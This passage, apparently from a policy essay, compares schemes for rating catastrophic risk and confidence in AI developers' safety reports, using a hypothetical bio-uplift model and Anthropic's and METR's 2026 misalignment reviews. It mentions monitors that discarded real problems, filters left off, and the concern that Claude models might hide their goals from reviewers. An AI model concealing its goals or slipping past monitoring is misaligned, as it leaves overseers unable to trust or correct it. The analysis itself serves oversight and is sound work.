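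The experts have little evidence. The company has run one uplift study, a trial of how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. Novices who used Model H wrote better plans for laboratory work than novices who had only the internet. A few biologists thought the plans looked workable, but nobody has repeated the study or tried the plans in a laboratory.

### Same evidence, different tiers

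Some schemes need extra rules to produce a tier. The risk matrix here has a row for each tenfold range of probability, and the company marks the row containing the middle estimate. The fixed safety margin divides the limit by three, so a middle estimate above 0.33% triggers the safeguards. For the pedigree, the company scores the study from 0 to 4 on each of proxy, empirical basis, method, validation and theory, and it relies on the middle estimate only if every score is at least 2. If the company has no usable probability under a scheme, it puts the model in the higher tier by default.

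| Scheme | Result for Model H | Tier | What triggers the safeguards | What an outside reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, one cell | 0.1–1% row | Lower | Middle estimate in a row above the limit | Rough size of the risk |
| Matrix, shaded cells | Two rows, 0.1–10% | Higher | Any shaded row above the limit | The evidence fits both tiers |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.2% | Higher | Mean above 1% | One exact-looking number |
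| Geometric mean | 0.53% | Lower | Mean above 1% | Another exact-looking number, less than half as large |
| Interval | 0.1–3% | Higher | Upper probability above 1% | How far the experts disagree |
| Likelihood and confidence | Limited evidence, low agreement | Higher | Lack of high confidence that the risk is below 1% | The evidence is poor, but the risk could be any size |
| Level of precision | Effective ignorance | Higher | No probability the company can defend | The company does not know the probability |
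| Pedigree | (1, 2, 2, 1, 1) | Higher | Any score below 2, or middle estimate above 1% | Which parts of the study are weak |
| Fixed margin | 0.5%, with a trigger at 0.33% | Higher | Middle estimate above 0.33% | How much caution the company added |

Only a single matrix cell or a geometric mean puts Model H in the lower tier. Both reflect the middle of the experts' range, so the 3% estimate has little or no influence on them.

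Seven schemes put Model H in the higher tier, but three of them do so only because of the default rule. Those three (the confidence scale, the levels of precision and the pedigree scores) show that the evidence is poor, but not that the risk is above 1%. If the default were the lower tier, only four of the nine schemes would put Model H in the higher one. A company that adopted any of those three schemes would therefore still have to decide the hardest question separately, which is what to do when it doesn't know whether the risk is above 1%.

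The experts' numbers are also used differently under each scheme. The interval runs from 0.1% to 3% because those were the lowest and highest answers. To report the same figures as bounds on the precision scale, the company would have to explain why the true probability was unlikely to lie far outside them, and one study of written plans isn't enough to do that. It could still report that the model probably makes novices better at planning, which is a more modest claim about a different quantity.

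### Better evidence or greater danger

Suppose the evidence improves but the middle estimate stays the same. Independent teams repeat the study with harmless laboratory procedures, and new records show how often groups attempt attacks. The experts' estimates move to 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%, and the pedigree scores rise to (3, 4, 3, 3, 2). This is a simplified example, since real evidence about biological attacks is unlikely ever to be this good.

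Alternatively, suppose the danger rises and the evidence stays as weak as it was at the start. The company had planned to offer Model H only to vetted users but now decides to offer it to everybody. Each expert thinks this makes an attack five times as likely, so their estimates rise to 0.5%, 2.5% and 15%. A tier defined only by capability would stay the same, because the model's abilities have not changed.

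| Scheme | Better evidence | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, one cell | Same row; lower tier | One row up; higher tier |
| Matrix, shaded cells | One row; lower tier | Three rows; higher tier |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5%; lower tier | 6%; higher tier |
| Geometric mean | 0.49%; lower tier | 2.7%; higher tier |
| Interval | 0.4–0.6%; lower tier | 0.5–15%; higher tier |
| Likelihood and confidence | Exceptionally unlikely, high confidence; lower tier | Limited evidence, low agreement; higher tier |
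| Level of precision | Bounds of 0.4% and 0.6%; lower tier | Effective ignorance; higher tier |
| Pedigree | (3, 4, 3, 3, 2); lower tier | (1, 2, 2, 1, 1); higher tier |
| Fixed margin | 0.5%; higher tier | 2.5%; higher tier |

The schemes now assign the same tier in almost every case, but the tiers could easily mislead somebody who follows the model from one report to the next. Model H started in the higher tier under most of the schemes. If the evidence improves, it moves to the lower tier, and the reader may conclude that the model has become safer. If every expert instead comes to think the risk is five times as large, it stays in the higher tier, and the reader may conclude that nothing has changed.

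The results behind the tiers are more informative, but most of them reflect either better evidence or greater danger, not both. A single matrix cell and a geometric mean barely change when the evidence improves. The confidence scale, the levels of precision and the pedigree scores don't change when the danger increases, because the company's knowledge hasn't changed. The arithmetic mean reflects both, but its fall from 1.2% to 0.5% with better evidence looks like a fall in the risk itself. With a fixed margin, the model stays in the same tier even when the company obtains much better evidence.

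Intervals best distinguish better evidence from greater danger. At the start, the highest estimate is 30 times the lowest. With better evidence, that ratio falls to 1.5 and the middle of the interval stays the same. With greater danger, the ratio stays at 30 and both ends rise fivefold. Readers have to look at the ratio in this case, because the width grows from 2.9 to 14.5 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a loss of knowledge. Shaded cells give a similar but cruder picture. The third shaded row makes the experts appear to disagree more than before, although their estimates still differ by the same factor.

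Even an interval can mislead if the experts converge without new evidence. Suppose they meet, hear one another's numbers and settle on 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The interval is identical to the one produced by years of better research. Only the pedigree scores, still at (1, 2, 2, 1, 1), show that the evidence has not improved.

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) make the same point with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the system at random, so it can compare the results with ordinary care, and it records when clinicians overrule the system. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to keep using the system.

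Srivastava and Sah propose that an organisation should take a decision only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the decision exceeds a threshold. The organisation sets this threshold in advance, and higher when a mistake would be worse. The rule is sensible, but they let the organisation measure its confidence with anything from Bayesian probabilities to expert judgement. For Model H, the company would still need something like the pedigree scores to work out how confident it should be. An interval and a pedigree together distinguish all the cases here, including the one in which the experts merely converge.

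### The August rating with a separate grade

Anthropic's misalignment ratings changed in both ways in 2026. Between the February and August ratings, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. This is close to the "greater danger" case, since the risk rose but the main label stayed the same. The table below splits each rating into a level and a confidence grade. The grades are illustrative, because Anthropic did not publish any.

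| Report | Published rating | Level | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Very low but not negligible | Very low | Medium |
| April | Very low, but higher than before | Very low, and rising | Medium |
| August | Low | Very low, treated as low | Low |

The "medium" for February reflects an outside review. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

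A split rating would have kept the August level at "very low", because Anthropic attributed the published "low" to increased uncertainty. Readers would have learned that Anthropic's main estimate had changed little but that its trust in the estimate had fallen. They could then have asked what would restore that trust. Better monitoring might help, since Mowshowitz reports that the second stage of the company's monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems.

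If Anthropic had instead concluded that the summer's incidents made catastrophe more likely, the split rating would have been "low, medium confidence". Having to rate risk and confidence separately would have made the company choose between the two conclusions.

Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium". Unless the risk levels are strictly defined, adding a confidence grade won't show whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk or only about what the levels mean.

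METR has already separated the two judgements, accepting a risk level while rejecting the company's evidence for it. In its updated review of Anthropic's February section on automated R&D, METR rated each main claim on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. It found "significant issues" with the rigour behind the claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. It still agreed with the claim, because it had its own test results and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use.

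### Developers grading their own evidence

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If Anthropic added a confidence grade to its reports, the same two people would presumably approve it. They would also decide whether to release the model.

The February section on automated R&D shows how a company's evidence can lean one way without anyone being dishonest. Most of Anthropic's tests no longer distinguished between models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, the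 survey would still have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, this counted one missing answer as a "no". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think they involved strong pressure, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". These changes are easy to make and would have raised the survey's pedigree more than any rewriting of the conclusion.

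Experts expect this sort of problem. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44), and they firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43).

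Private-sector participants were less worried about the quality of the evidence. They gave 0.67 to the statement that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate, compared with 1.46 from everyone else. This difference supports the idea that companies grade their own evidence generously, but only weakly, because the private-sector group was small and not limited to AI developers, and some of its members may have known the tests better.

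The consequences of a grade affect how a developer is tempted to assign it. Under the pedigree rule, the company could move Model H to the lower tier by raising three scores from 1 to 2, and a reasonable person might defend each increase. The company would then avoid the cost of the safeguards without having improved the study.

A developer can also gain from a *low* grade. Suppose the expert who said 3% relied mainly on the uplift study. The company could declare the study too weak to count and drop that estimate. The remaining range, 0.1% to 0.5%, is entirely below the limit, so Model H would move to the lower tier because the evidence against it was poor. This would be hard to spot because it looks like scientific caution. A tier rule can guard against it by allowing a low grade to widen a range or trigger a precaution, but never to remove an estimate. The company would also have to apply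 the same standard to its reassuring evidence, since the expert who said 0.1% may have had no better study.

Mowshowitz suspects that companies will bend their rules in any case. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their rules don't cover. A confidence grade gives them more discretion to do either.

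An honest grade can also be wrong. Anthropic would probably have graded its confidence in its classifiers as high before it found the eleven-month gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the scale of that gap.

### The cost of independent grading

Checking whether a grade of "weak" or "medium" is right takes much longer than assigning it. METR officially began reviewing the section on automated R&D on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic the two versions of its review on 27 April. The review of that one section took 52 days, while Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment on a whole report within 30 days. The August report ran to 186 pages, and another is due within six months.

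Internal checks also take people away from other work. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the 2025 pilot report was about 60 pages long, and a separate team at Anthropic with access to the same information checked its facts. The speaker says Anthropic called it a "risk report" because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached. That was a useful warning about confidence, but few readers would have inferred it from the title.

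Expert time is scarce outside the companies as well. In the study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, only nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached agreed to give estimates. A regulator that wanted five independent scorers for every important number in every report would soon run out of people. It would do better to reserve full scoring for estimates close to a limit. The estimates for Model H would qualify, but those for a model whose experts all said one in a million would not.

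AI could do some of the checking. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic's August report had a review by Claude, which included one of his own concerns about the company's tests. Such a review is an easy way to find gaps in an argument, but it is a poor substitute for an independent grade when the question is whether Claude models might hide their goals.

Independence is hard to secure even with human reviewers. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits that found that in many supposedly external assessments, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto unwelcome results. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's February review but did not use it, and METR wants future vetoes to cover only confidential details. Under its policy, Anthropic must now exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company and should avoid teams whose success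 depends entirely on working with AI companies. But the policy requires a review only in limited circumstances, and Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request one for August.

Ziosi and colleagues list several possible remedies: public or pooled funding, a regulator that assigns reviewers in rotation from a list of auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation would help least at first, because only a handful of organisations have the skills and computing power for this work. A right to publish would cost almost nothing and would matter most when a company and its reviewer gave different grades.

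Two companies with the same three estimates could also put Model H in different tiers just by pooling them differently. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies already use thresholds in different ways, some to stop a release and others to add safeguards, and often without a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' schemes against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

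Confidence grades would add another inconsistency, because one company's "weak" might be another's "medium". Even three researchers working together on the loss-of-control studies agreed only slightly more often than chance. A regulator could reduce this by publishing a set of graded examples, including one like Model H's uplift study, and asking each company to score them before scoring its own evidence. If a company rated the uplift example "strong", readers would have reason to discount its other grades.

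Experts seem to support stating uncertainty despite the practical difficulties. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that thresholds should account for uncertainties scored 1.38. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges scored 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, the largest neutral share for any statement. Opinion on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release averaged 0.00, mainly because current estimates are so unreliable. In a public consultation held alongside the survey, one participant complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". These answers are more consistent with a system in which numbers and evidence grades both inform a decision than with one in which a single number determines it. However, they date from 2024, and the survey did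 not ask about confidence grades.

### Additions that leave the tiers alone

Companies could add much of this to their reports without changing their thresholds or safeguards. The summary table in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 ends with a row for the overall risk assessment. Another row could give a confidence grade and the main reason for it. In the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, internal and outside reviewers already stated their confidence separately from the level of risk.

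A second addition would be a line explaining any change in a rating since the previous report. The company would state whether its estimate, its evidence or its definition of the category had changed. In August 2026, Anthropic's line for misalignment would have recorded less trust in the evidence and a narrower definition. Readers instead had to piece this together from two long documents.

The summary could show the outside reviewer's grade beside the company's own. This would take little extra work, because Anthropic's policy already calls for reviewers to assess the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. Readers would see any disagreement between the two grades and could turn to the review for the reasons. A blank space would show that nobody outside the company had reviewed the evidence.

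If a company has numerical estimates, it should publish the lowest, highest and pooled figures, and name the pooling rule. The full entry for Model H might read: "Higher tier, as a precaution. Yearly probability 0.1% to 3%, middle estimate 0.5%, limit 1%. Evidence weak: one study of written plans, not repeated. No outside review." After the evidence improved, the entry would give a range of 0.4% to 0.6% and a grade of "strong", with a note that the middle estimate had not changed. After the wider release, it would give a range of 0.5% to 15% and a grade of "weak", with a note that the risk had risen because more people could use the model. Each entry takes up a few lines, and readers could tell a change in the evidence from a change in the risk.

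A company that cannot defend any numbers could replace the range in the same entry with ratings of evidence and agreement. It could then no longer show a rise in danger, so the line about what had changed would matter more.

Developers can already do all of this under existing rules. The EU Code lets them choose the format of a risk estimate, so a signatory could put a range, a grade and a reason in its next Model Report. The AI Office would see them, but the public might not unless the company also included them in the system card it publishes with the model.
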